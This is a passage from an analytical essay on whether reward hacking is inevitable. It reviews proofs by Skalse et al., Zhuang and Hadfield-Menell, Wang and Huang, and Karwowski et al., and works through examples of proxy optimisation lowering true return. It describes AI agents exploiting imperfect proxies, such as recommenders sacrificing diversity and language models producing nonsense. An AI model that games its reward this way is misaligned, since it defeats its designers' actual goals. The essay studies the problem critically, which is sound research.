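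For example, suppose three inputs in a row each have the value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. Whatever order a search follows, it finds a 1 on the first try for four of the functions, on the second try for two, and on the third try for one. The eighth function has no 1 to find. Now suppose people meet only the functions that never decrease from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at the right finds a 1 on the first try for three of these four, while a search that starts at the left does so for only one. The theorem is still true, but its average over all eight functions doesn't describe the four that people meet.

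Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. The four functions above are not closed under permutation, because shuffling 001 can give 010, which is not one of them. Igel and Toussaint report that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets, and that the problem classes people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed.

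The measure-zero result holds for every distribution with a density, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem needs a very particular average. But the measure-zero result has a much weaker conclusion. It establishes only that an inversion exists, and doesn't describe how well algorithms perform, as the no-free-lunch theorem does.

Smoothed analysis is a way to get from a worst case to a statement about likely cases. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2001, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, for the simplex algorithm, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The algorithm is usually fast, although mathematicians have constructed inputs on which common versions take exponentially long. Spielman and Teng take the worst possible input $x$, add a small amount of normal noise $\sigma g$, and ask for the expected running time $T$:

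$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[T(x + \sigma g)\big].$$

They prove that this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In an overview also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, they conclude that slightly noisy inputs are unlikely to be bad for an algorithm with such a guarantee.

Noise would not remove inversions, however. It helps the simplex algorithm by moving it away from rare bad inputs, but unhackable proxies are themselves rare, and noise moves a proxy off the ray. A smoothed result about reward hacking would have to concern the size of the loss, and the error bound gives a crude version. Suppose that, in the environment with 100 states and five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the proxy adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.01 to each of the 500 true rewards. This proxy is hackable with probability one, but with a probability of about 97% every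 error is below 0.04 in magnitude, so optimising the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.8 out of 10.

The 97% depends entirely on the noise we assumed. Real errors may be larger, and they may cluster where an agent can exploit them. But the assumption is explicit, so someone can check it against a real proxy.

### Policies that training is unlikely to visit

An inversion does harm during training only if the optimiser moves from the policy with the higher true return to the one with the higher proxy return. Skalse and colleagues see the main problem with the strictness of their definition in policies that have low proxy return and high true return. These policies create inversions, but an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to discover them. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

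Suppose washing dishes badly returns 0 and washing them well returns 10 under both rewards. Solving climate change leaves most of the dishes dirty, so its proxy return is 1, but its true return is a million. Washing dishes well and solving climate change therefore form an inversion with an enormous gap. An agent that goes from washing badly to washing well gains 10 under both rewards and never gets close to solving climate change.

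Counting only policies with nearly the highest proxy return would exclude the climate policy, but other inversions would remain, by Corollary 2. However, all the policies in that set have almost the same proxy return, so differences in proxy return would do little to move training from one to another.

Skalse and colleagues are more worried about simple policies with low proxy return and high true return. Training could reach one of these early. People would then trust the proxy, and further optimisation would lower the true return.

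Skalse and colleagues left the path of training out of their definition because nobody can predict it well. Agents often settle on policies that are far from optimal even under the proxy, and a better optimiser can change their behaviour abruptly. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that other researchers trained until it cartwheeled, beating earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. An unhackable proxy would be safe despite such surprises, which is a good reason to want one. Not knowing the path means we can neither rule out the hack nor forecast it, but it doesn't make the bad paths likely.

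### Weak and strong claims in the original paper

Skalse and colleagues are cautious in some places, but much less so in their abstract. It describes reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that "leads to poor performance", although the formal definition requires only that a suitable pair of policies exist. The abstract also states that, when policies can randomise freely, a pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant. Theorem 1 is weaker, because it also exempts equivalent rewards.

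"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges in its introduction that its conservative definitions weaken its conclusions. It calls for research on when a hackable proxy is safe in an approximate or probabilistic sense, or under limited optimisation. Its limitations section says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and calls for extensive experiments to learn what makes hacking frequent or severe.

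The section on implications contains the stronger claims, that a reward for a narrow task and a reward for broad human values "will invariably be hackable", and that a reward function must therefore encode broad values "or risk being hacked". The first claim may mean very little in practice. The dishwashing agent's reward, for example, is hackable only because the agent could have been doing something far more valuable.

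The remark quoted earlier, that learned rewards cannot be safely optimised, comes from the same section. Just before it, the paper observes that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. The paper recommends using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. This advice fits the cautious reading better. It makes sense if a hackable proxy may or may not produce a bad policy, but there would be little point in training the policy if the proxy nearly always produced a bad one.

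### How later papers use the theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates the theorem as showing that hacking is inevitable on large policy sets. But it lists its all-or-nothing definition as a limitation, and concedes that "small, rare value inversions" are unlikely to matter much for safety in practice.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of training on human ratings, cites the theorem under the heading "Optimizing for an imperfect reward proxy leads to reward hacking". It accurately credits Skalse and colleagues with showing that unhackable proxies are "very rare in complex environments", although one state with three actions is already complex enough. But the rarity of unhackable proxies does not by itself show that optimisation leads to hacking. The same paragraph includes more relevant evidence, such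 as the finding that language models often learn to produce nonsense when they train without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Some claims that reward hacking is inevitable don't rest on the theorem. Wang and colleagues argue that the tendency to exploit a flawed proxy follows inevitably from compressed objectives, unconstrained optimisation and static evaluation. Two of these three conditions concern how people train and evaluate the model, so the claim doesn't cover every imperfect proxy. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, appeals to Goodhart's law and concludes that any proxy metric "will eventually be exploited" under optimisation pressure. Goodhart's law is a generalisation from experience, and "eventually" doesn't specify how much pressure it takes.

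*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more careful about drawing practical conclusions from mathematics. It includes a worked example with five possible outputs and warns that neither of the two simplified optimisation models in it is "evidence about the frequency or severity of hacking in deployed LLMs".

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability". They cite Skalse and colleagues for the definition of the problem but derive the result from their own axioms, one of which is that the agent's effort responds to how people evaluate it. Theorem 1 does not make this assumption about the optimiser.

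## What do proofs that call reward hacking inevitable assume about the optimiser?

To prove that hacking will happen, and not merely that it could, one has to specify how the agent chooses what to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do this, and so do Wang and Huang. In both models the agent divides limited resources among several things that the designer values, and the proxy counts only some of them. (Another "inevitability" theorem, about choosing the best of n samples, comes up later, with the question of how much optimisation it takes to find a hack.)

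### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. True utility $U(s)$ plays the part that true return has played so far, and it rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if

$$C(s) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute. The lowest value that attribute $i$ can take is $b_i$. The proxy rises with each of the $J < L$ attributes it mentions and ignores the rest. All three functions are continuous. The agent may take any path through the feasible states, as long as its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value. The authors call this "complete optimization".

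Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement, no attribute can go below 0, and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. True utility is then 16. As the agent shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, true utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0.

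That end point follows from the paper's first theorem. If the agent's path settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher.

This argument works only if the attributes compete for resources, as the rooms do when the cleaning robot has a weak battery but not when it has a full one.

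Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an omitted attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, and their second theorem gives the condition for one. Suppose that for every $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and true utility of at least $u$ is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or brings true utility below $u$. Then for every proxy that omits something, every omitted attribute $k$ and every $u$, complete optimisation eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, provided that $b_k$ is low enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, there is some proxy for which this doesn't happen.

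The proof of the main direction starts from the state with the highest proxy utility among those with true utility of at least $u$. If $b_k$ is low enough, the agent can still lower attribute $k$ from there and raise a mentioned one. This gives a state with higher proxy utility, which must have true utility below $u$. An agent that approaches the maximum proxy utility must therefore also end up with true utility below $u$.

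### Falling short and net harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tests this result with a smaller example. It has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, and the proxy counts only $x$. A state is feasible if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises the proxy pushes beauty to its minimum. The first two rows of the table are Neth's cases, with a minimum beauty of 0, and the third lowers the minimum to −10.

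| Start $(x, y)$ | Lowest possible beauty | True utility at start | True utility at end | Shortfall from best state | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | +0.25 |
| (2, 2) | −10 | 4 | −5.68 | 12.32 | −9.68 |

The shortfall is what the designer loses by maximising the proxy instead of true utility. Net harm is again the loss relative to the starting point. Neth calls these ideal and actual proxy loss. The shortfall is never smaller than the net harm, because the best state is at least as good as the start. In the second row, the agent falls well short of the best state but still leaves the designer slightly better off than at the start.

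The compactness condition holds in all three rows, so it does not by itself determine whether net harm occurs. The theorem guarantees net harm only when the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The recommender system, which the paper presents as meeting the theorem's conditions, never reaches unlimited losses. Because its constraint uses squares, a diversity of −5 uses as much of the budget as +5, so the agent has no reason to go below zero. Final true utility is at least 10 whichever attributes the proxy includes.

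Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a floor. Returns in the finite environments of the earlier sections have a floor, because no policy earns less than 0 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The conclusion about arbitrarily large losses therefore doesn't apply to them, though smaller losses can occur. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers were also concerned about how far the results apply to current real-world settings, and found the conditions not very transparent.

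Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum, which guarantees a shortfall. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature $k$ start above its minimum and that every feasible state with $k$ at its minimum be worse than the starting state, which guarantees net harm. Unlike (2, 2), Neth's case (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because no state without beauty does better than 4.25.

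Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to establish, since the first theorem has already put the agent in a state with $k$ at its minimum. But it does tell the designer what to check. It can also fail when net harm occurs. In the recommender example, a state with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.8 has a true utility of 17.3, more than the 16 at the start, so Actual Balance fails. The agent still ends at 14.1, because it gives up well-being as well.

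### Diminishing returns and unlimited optimisation

To find out when compactness holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Sensitivity can fall as the attribute grows because people value each extra unit less (decreasing marginal utility) or because each extra unit costs more (increasing opportunity cost). The authors prove that compactness holds if three conditions are met. Each sensitivity must never rise as its attribute grows, and must tend to zero. $U$ and $C$ must be sums of separate terms, one per attribute. And $\partial C/\partial s_i$ must stay above some positive number. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Neth's example the cost of beauty flattens out at very low values, which breaks the third condition,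 yet compactness holds.

Without diminishing returns, the result depends on which attribute the proxy includes. Neth gives a linear case in which $x + y \le 5$ and true utility is $x + 2y$. Suppose neither attribute can fall below −10. Optimising a proxy that includes only $y$ gives $y = 15$ and $x = -10$, with a true utility of 20, the highest possible. Optimising a proxy that includes only $x$ gives $x = 15$ and $y = -10$, with a true utility of −5. Omitting $x$ does no damage because a unit of $y$ always adds more true utility than a unit of $x$, however much $y$ there already is.

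The proofs also assume that the agent optimises its proxy all the way to the maximum. In the third row of the table, the last part of that optimisation lowers beauty from 0 to −10 and raises happiness by only 0.07. If the agent stopped when its proxy utility was 0.1 below the maximum, and wasted no resources, true utility would be 4.64 instead of −5.68. That would be a net loss for an agent that started at (3, 3) but a gain for one that started at (2, 2). As Neth notes, the theorems cover only the long run, and we would have to assume something about the agent's path to learn how soon the losses occur.

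Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how other changes to the agent remove the guarantee of harm. If the agent must keep the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy matches the designer's utility function on the others, every gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and must keep beauty constant raises happiness to 3.58 and stops, with a true utility of 6.58.

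The designer may also step in while the agent is working. This doesn't help against an agent that destroys diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, so in the worst case the designer can only switch the agent off immediately. But if the agent never wastes resources, optimising a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity raises true utility at first. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so optimising for revenue and engagement raises true utility until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who stops the agent there keeps a true utility of 20. Neth objects that the designer would have to know the sensitivity of every attribute, and designers use proxies because they can't measure things like that.

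A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. When the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads an optimiser of unlimited power to the worst of the feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

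However, the weights may have to be very wrong. In Neth's example with a minimum of 0, a proxy that weights happiness twice as heavily as beauty ends with a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. To end at 4.25, the proxy has to weight happiness at least 19 times as heavily. So although Cross and colleagues specify what the optimiser does in the limit, their result about proxies is again an existence result. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work by its first author, acknowledges this. It adds that a prior favouring simple proxies doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because the choice of formal language that defines "simple" can make the probability arbitrarily large or small.

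### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang don't need unlimited optimisation or unlimited losses. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, and they start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output is a list of $N \ge 2$ numbers, $q_1, \dots, q_N$.
2. The evaluation reduces this list to $K < N$ numbers.
3. The way the agent divides its effort responds positively to the evaluation.
4. The efforts $e_1, \dots, e_N$ add up to at most $B$.
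5. The number of qualities grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools that the agent can combine.

The main result, Proposition 1, uses only the first four. The designer's objective is $\sum_i w_i q_i$ with positive weights $w_i$. Effort on a quality improves it with diminishing returns, so $q_i = g_i(e_i)$ for some increasing, strictly concave function $g_i$. The agent then maximises $\sum_i \tilde w_i g_i(e_i)$ within its budget, with effective weights

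$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i, \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i > 0$ is the reward for quality $i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's objective, drives the agent. In Proposition 1, the agent's allocation differs from the best one and gives a lower value of the designer's objective. According to the proposition, the agent also puts no more effort into unmeasured qualities than the best allocation does, and strictly less if both allocations give every quality some effort.

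Suppose two qualities have equal true weights of 1, the effort budget is 1, and $g_i(e) = \sqrt{e}$. The evaluation measures only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With square-root production, the best efforts are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first quality and 20% into the second. The designer gets $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.34$, whereas an even split would give $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$.

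The trained agent delivers a value of 1.34, about 5% below the best possible. Training causes net harm only if the reference policy was worth more than that. If the untrained agent wasted half its effort and divided the rest evenly, it delivered a value of 1, and training raised that by a third. An untrained agent that already split its full effort evenly would deliver less after training. The model has no starting policy, so Proposition 1 can't distinguish the two cases.

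Wang and Huang propose to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, so the agent with $\lambda = 0$ could serve as the reference. The shortfall would then be net harm, but only because the formula gives an agent without evaluation exactly the designer's weights. Real models need to be trained on a reward because they don't already have those weights.

The shortfall can even be zero. Suppose $g_i(e) = e/(1+e)$, the budget is 1, and the measured quality has a true weight of 10 and the unmeasured one a weight of 1. The best allocation and the agent's allocation then both put all the effort into the measured quality. Wang and Huang nevertheless state Proposition 1 for all production functions with diminishing returns, and argue that their conclusion becomes stronger when some qualities receive no effort. The strict result holds if the first bit of effort on each quality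 is infinitely productive, as it is with square roots, because the best allocation then puts some effort into every quality. Neth's Minimal Balance condition plays a similar role in the other model.

### From responding to the evaluation to maximising it

Axiom 3 requires only that effort respond to the evaluation, but the proof uses an agent that exactly maximises a particular weighted sum. Wang and Huang write that no alignment researcher should find any of the axioms deniable, since an agent that ignored its evaluation could not learn from it. That is a fair defence of Axiom 3, but it doesn't justify assuming exact maximisation. In the example with two qualities, if an agent puts 30% of its effort into the measured quality before training and 50% afterwards, it has responded as the axiom requires and reached the best allocation.

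The authors add exact maximisation as a separate "Behavioral Regularity Assumption". They defend it by saying the agent need only behave *as if* it maximised such a sum, and they suggest checking this with a standard economic test of whether a set of choices is consistent with maximising some objective. Passing the test would show that such an objective exists, but not that it gives each unmeasured quality $(1-\lambda)$ times its true weight, and Proposition 1 depends on those weights.

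Axiom 2 is also weaker than what the proof uses. Suppose the evaluation gives the agent a single score equal to the designer's objective, $q_1 + q_2$. This score reduces two numbers to one, as the axiom requires, and the authors explicitly put no restriction on how an evaluation does this. Yet an agent that maximises this score splits its effort evenly and loses nothing. The proof excludes this case because its effective weights assume that the evaluation rewards some qualities separately and ignores the others.

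Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection. They consider a single end-to-end reward model that judges all of an agent's work, and reply that one score gives one dimension of feedback however complex the model is, so the agent can optimise in only one direction and all the others are "uncontrolled". This is true, but the designer's objective is also a single number. Changes that leave $q_1 + q_2$ the same are uncontrolled even under the perfect score, and the designer is indifferent to them.

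A real overall score won't match the designer's objective exactly. The loss depends on how badly the score weights the qualities, which the number of dimensions doesn't determine. In the example, the agent achieves a share of the best value equal to the cosine of the angle between the effective and true weights. This angle is 18 degrees when the evaluation ignores the second quality. If the evaluation instead gives that quality a reward weight of 0.8, the angle is 3 degrees and the loss is about 0.1%.

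The fifth axiom supports a further claim, that hacking gets worse without bound as agents acquire more tools. The number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang argue that budgets for evaluation will grow more slowly, so the measured share of qualities tends to zero. They then infer that distortion grows, citing Proposition 1, which doesn't establish how distortion varies with that share. In the square-root example with many qualities, all true and reward weights equal to 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent whose evaluation measures a share $c$ of the qualities achieves

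$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{1+3c}}$$

of the best value. The loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation measures a third of the qualities, and shrinks to nothing as $c$ goes to zero. An evaluation that covers almost nothing barely disturbs the weights that the agent already has, which the model assumes are right. The loss could grow if the few measured qualities carried ever larger rewards, but that would be another assumption.

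### When a bonus does more harm than good

Wang and Huang present Proposition 1 as an instance of an older result in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

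In one of that paper's models, paying for measured performance does cause net harm. A building contractor divides working time between a task that the owner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and one that the owner can't, such as attention to detail. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't care how they are divided, so under a fixed wage the owner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for finishing on schedule, however small, moves all the contractor's time to the measured task, and the job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured task gets no time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract therefore pays a fixed wage.

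This conclusion is stronger than Proposition 1 and rests on stronger assumptions. The contractor maximises exactly and has no preference of their own between the tasks, so even the smallest bonus fully determines how they divide their effort. The agent in the 80/20 example retains half of its concern for the designer's objective, so a much larger reward shifts only some of its effort. The conclusion also depends on the unmeasured task being essential, because otherwise the owner might gain more from the extra punctuality than they lost in detail.

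The two tasks must also compete for the contractor's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula for the best bonus, for cases in which the agent works on both tasks. If the agent's performance on one task is measurable without error and the other can't be measured at all, the best bonus for the first is

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is the rate at which effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly to the agent, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that task more costly. If both benefits are 1 and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If effort on one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5. If teaching basic skills makes it easier for a teacher to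 teach reasoning, rewarding test scores would improve both.

Wang and Huang similarly note that effort spent on reasoning may improve both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer. Training on an evaluation that measures only accuracy would then raise coherence too. They argue that some under-investment remains as long as the overlap is imperfect, but this is again a shortfall from the best allocation, and the agent could still be better on both qualities than it was before training.

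## How often does optimising a randomly chosen proxy reduce the true reward?

None of the proofs so far gives a frequency. Getting one requires drawing proxies from a stated distribution, training on each, and counting how often the true return falls. Karwowski and colleagues did this in small simulated environments and found that the true return fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

### How the experiment worked

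The environments came from four families. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a square grid of up to 14 by 14 cells, and the run ends at either of two opposite corners. Cliff is a similar grid whose bottom row is a cliff, and an agent that moves next to the edge has a 50% chance of slipping over. RandomMDP has up to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities. In TreeMDP, the agent descends a tree in which half the leaves end the run and the other half lead back to the root.

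In each environment, the researchers drew two rewards at random. In most cases an ordinary state paid between −1 and 0, and a state that ends the run paid between 0 and 1. On some grids, they instead laid out a random path between the corners along which moving cost nothing. They then set a random share of the values to zero, from 10% to 90%. One of the two rewards, $R_0$, served as the true reward, and they mixed it with the other, $R_1$, to make ten proxies:

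$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1.$$

When $t$ is small, the proxy is almost the true reward. At $t = 1$ it is a separate random draw.

The researchers trained on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation strength, which they call optimisation pressure. One training method adds $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy's choice of action to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The other gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the highest proxy return still available after taking that action. In both methods, the policy is close to uniformly random when $\alpha$ is large and close to optimal for the proxy when $\alpha$ is small. They report the strength as $\lambda = e^{-\alpha}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

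Suppose two actions differ in $Q$ by 0.1. Under the second method, the agent picks the better one 54% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, 72% of the time at $\lambda = 0.9$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\lambda = 0.99$. The agent's choices change most near the top of the scale, and 20 of the 27 levels lie between 0.8 and 0.99.

To measure a fall, Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true return so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then compute

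$$\text{drop} = \max_\lambda J_{\text{true}}(\pi_\lambda) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1),$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy trained at strength $\lambda$. The drop is positive if the true return was higher at some weaker setting than at the strongest.

According to the paper's introduction, Goodharting occurs "with high probability" for a wide range of environments and rewards. Where it reports the 19.3%, the paper calls Goodharting "a common (albeit not universal) phenomenon". The second description fits the number better, because in the other 80.7% of data points, no weaker setting gave a higher true return than the strongest one.

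### Why the true return rises and then falls

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Together these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Each reward corresponds to a direction, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

Steepest ascent moves the point in the permitted direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope that direction is $r_{\text{proxy}}$, so the true return also rises if the angle $\theta$ between the projected rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face, where some visit count is zero. It then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest, and the true return may fall.

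For example, suppose that the cleaning robot cleans one room and then stops. Its policy is three probabilities, one for each room, so the polytope is a triangle with a room at each corner. The proxy pays 10 for the attic, 8 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, and the true rewards are 6, 10 and 0. The angle between them is 34 degrees. Starting from an even chance of each room, steepest ascent goes through these points:

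| Point on the path | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Kitchen reaches zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.11 | 7.78 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 6.00 |

At first the robot mainly learns to stop cleaning the kitchen, which is worthless under both rewards. After that, it can raise its proxy return only by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom, which lowers the true return by 0.18 on the rescaled measure.

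Let $\beta$ be the angle between the path's current direction and the proxy. The angle between the path and the true reward can be as large as $\beta + \theta$, and the true return falls when that angle exceeds 90 degrees. A fall is therefore possible only if

$$\beta > 90^\circ - \theta.$$

On the first stretch of the robot's path, $\beta$ is 0. On the second, $\beta$ is 79 degrees, so the true reward can fall if the angle between it and the proxy is more than 11 degrees. That angle is 34 degrees.

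Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster, per unit of distance, on a later stretch than on an earlier one. So $\beta$ never shrinks, and each turn may push it past the limit. More optimisation therefore makes the true reward more likely to fall. A larger $\theta$ does too, because it lowers the limit.

Passing the limit does not always make the true return fall, because the true reward may differ from the proxy in the opposite direction. With true rewards of 10, 3 and 0, the angle to the proxy is 32 degrees, about the same as before, but the true return rises throughout, from 4.33 to 10.

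The researchers expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path, since gradient-based methods also climb in the steepest available direction. But training a neural network adjusts its parameters, and a small change in those can move the visit counts in a quite different direction. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post summarising the paper similarly says that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike direct ascent through the polytope. The geometry shows how the true reward can fall, but the 19.3% figure does not apply to such models.

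### Stopping before the fall

The same condition gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the proxy is at most $\theta$ away from the true reward, and that training passes through policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2$ and so on. The designer should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin\theta\,\|r_{\text{proxy}}\|.$$

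The left side is the increase in proxy return per unit of distance between visit counts. If this rate is below the right side, the next step would lower the return under some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, and if it is above, the next step would lower it under none of them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate never increases during training, stopping here gives the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path.

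For the cleaning robot, the rate is 7.48 on the first stretch and 1.41 on the second. When $\theta$ is 34 degrees, the threshold is about 4.2, so the robot stops when the kitchen reaches zero, which is where the true return peaks. But the designer knows only the angle, so the rule stops the robot at the same point even if the true rewards are 10, 3 and 0. The true return is then 6.89, but it would have reached 10 if the robot had continued.

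In the experiments, the rule removed every fall, but it lost about 26% of the true reward on average over all data points. The average loss ranged from about 10% in RandomMDP to 44% in Cliff. Half of the RandomMDP runs lost almost nothing, and half of the Cliff runs lost more than 40%. Some runs gained, because full optimisation would have done worse.

Even among the runs where the true return would have fallen, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. According to a line the researchers fitted to those runs, it lost about 39% of the reward when the fall was tiny, and stopped causing a net loss only when the fall reached about 21% of the possible range. They recommend early stopping when avoiding any fall is essential.

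Another commenter on the blog post suspected that the rule would stop too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy in a Mario game rewards moving right. A true reward for falling into a pit would also rise at first, because an agent that moves right reaches the pit more often than one that presses buttons at random. To ensure that this true reward never decreased, the agent would have to stop before it learned to jump over the first pit. The reply was that a bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. This is correct if the bound is tight, but someone has to establish such a bound.

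Bounding the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward may be hard, because the angle gives every state and action equal weight, however rarely the agent encounters them. A commenter raised the story of the British offering a bounty for dead snakes, which matched their aim well until people began farming snakes. One of the researchers replied that two rewards can seem close on the behaviour people usually see and still be far apart by the paper's measure. So a designer who checks the proxy only on ordinary behaviour may badly underestimate $\theta$, and the guarantee then fails.

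A designer who can obtain a more accurate reward during training can also use the rule to decide when to do so. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the next step might lower the true return, switches to a better proxy with a smaller $\theta$, and continues training. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy if the proxies can become arbitrarily accurate.

### What the 19.3% is a frequency of

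The 30,400 data points are not independent. Each proxy appears twice, once for each training method, and ten proxies share each pair of random rewards, so there are about 1,520 separate draws. That is plenty for a stable percentage, but the percentage describes the mixture of cases that the researchers chose.

About half of the data points come from grids, 35% from RandomMDP and the rest from trees. Each combination of size, discount factor and share of zeros has the same weight, although nobody knows how common such combinations are among real tasks. In some combinations, the true reward cannot fall. As the paper describes it, the smallest RandomMDP has two states, both of which end the run, so the agent has nothing to decide. These cases make up about 4% of the data points.

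The figure also pools proxies that are nearly perfect with proxies that are nearly unrelated to the true reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the true return fell 4% of the time for the five closest proxies and 35% of the time for the five most distant ones. The pooled rate would be 19.5%, which is far from the rate for either group. A designer who knows roughly how close the proxy is to the true reward needs the rate at that distance. In follow-up experiments on RandomMDP, larger angles went with larger drops, and the angle explained about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. The true return also peaked later in training when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

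Drops of any size count towards the 19.3%, and large ones were much rarer than small ones. The follow-up experiments give a rough average, counting runs without a drop as zero. As the discount factor went from 0 to 1, the fitted average drop rose from 0.3% to 1.0% of the range between the worst and best policies. In the experiments that varied the number of states, it was 2% to 3%, with no clear trend. It fell only from 0.85% with two actions to 0.70% with 16, though the researchers call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant. The smallest drops may be numerical noise, since the program that calculated the policies used a tolerance of 0.001.

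The 19.3% figure also doesn't measure how many runs ended in net harm, with a true return below that of the uniformly random starting policy. In the cleaning example, the true return falls from 7.78 to 6 but stays above its starting value of 5.33. The figure includes runs in which the true return fell from the beginning without ever rising, although the researchers argue that these are very rare when $\theta$ is below 90 degrees.

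### Random proxies in high dimensions

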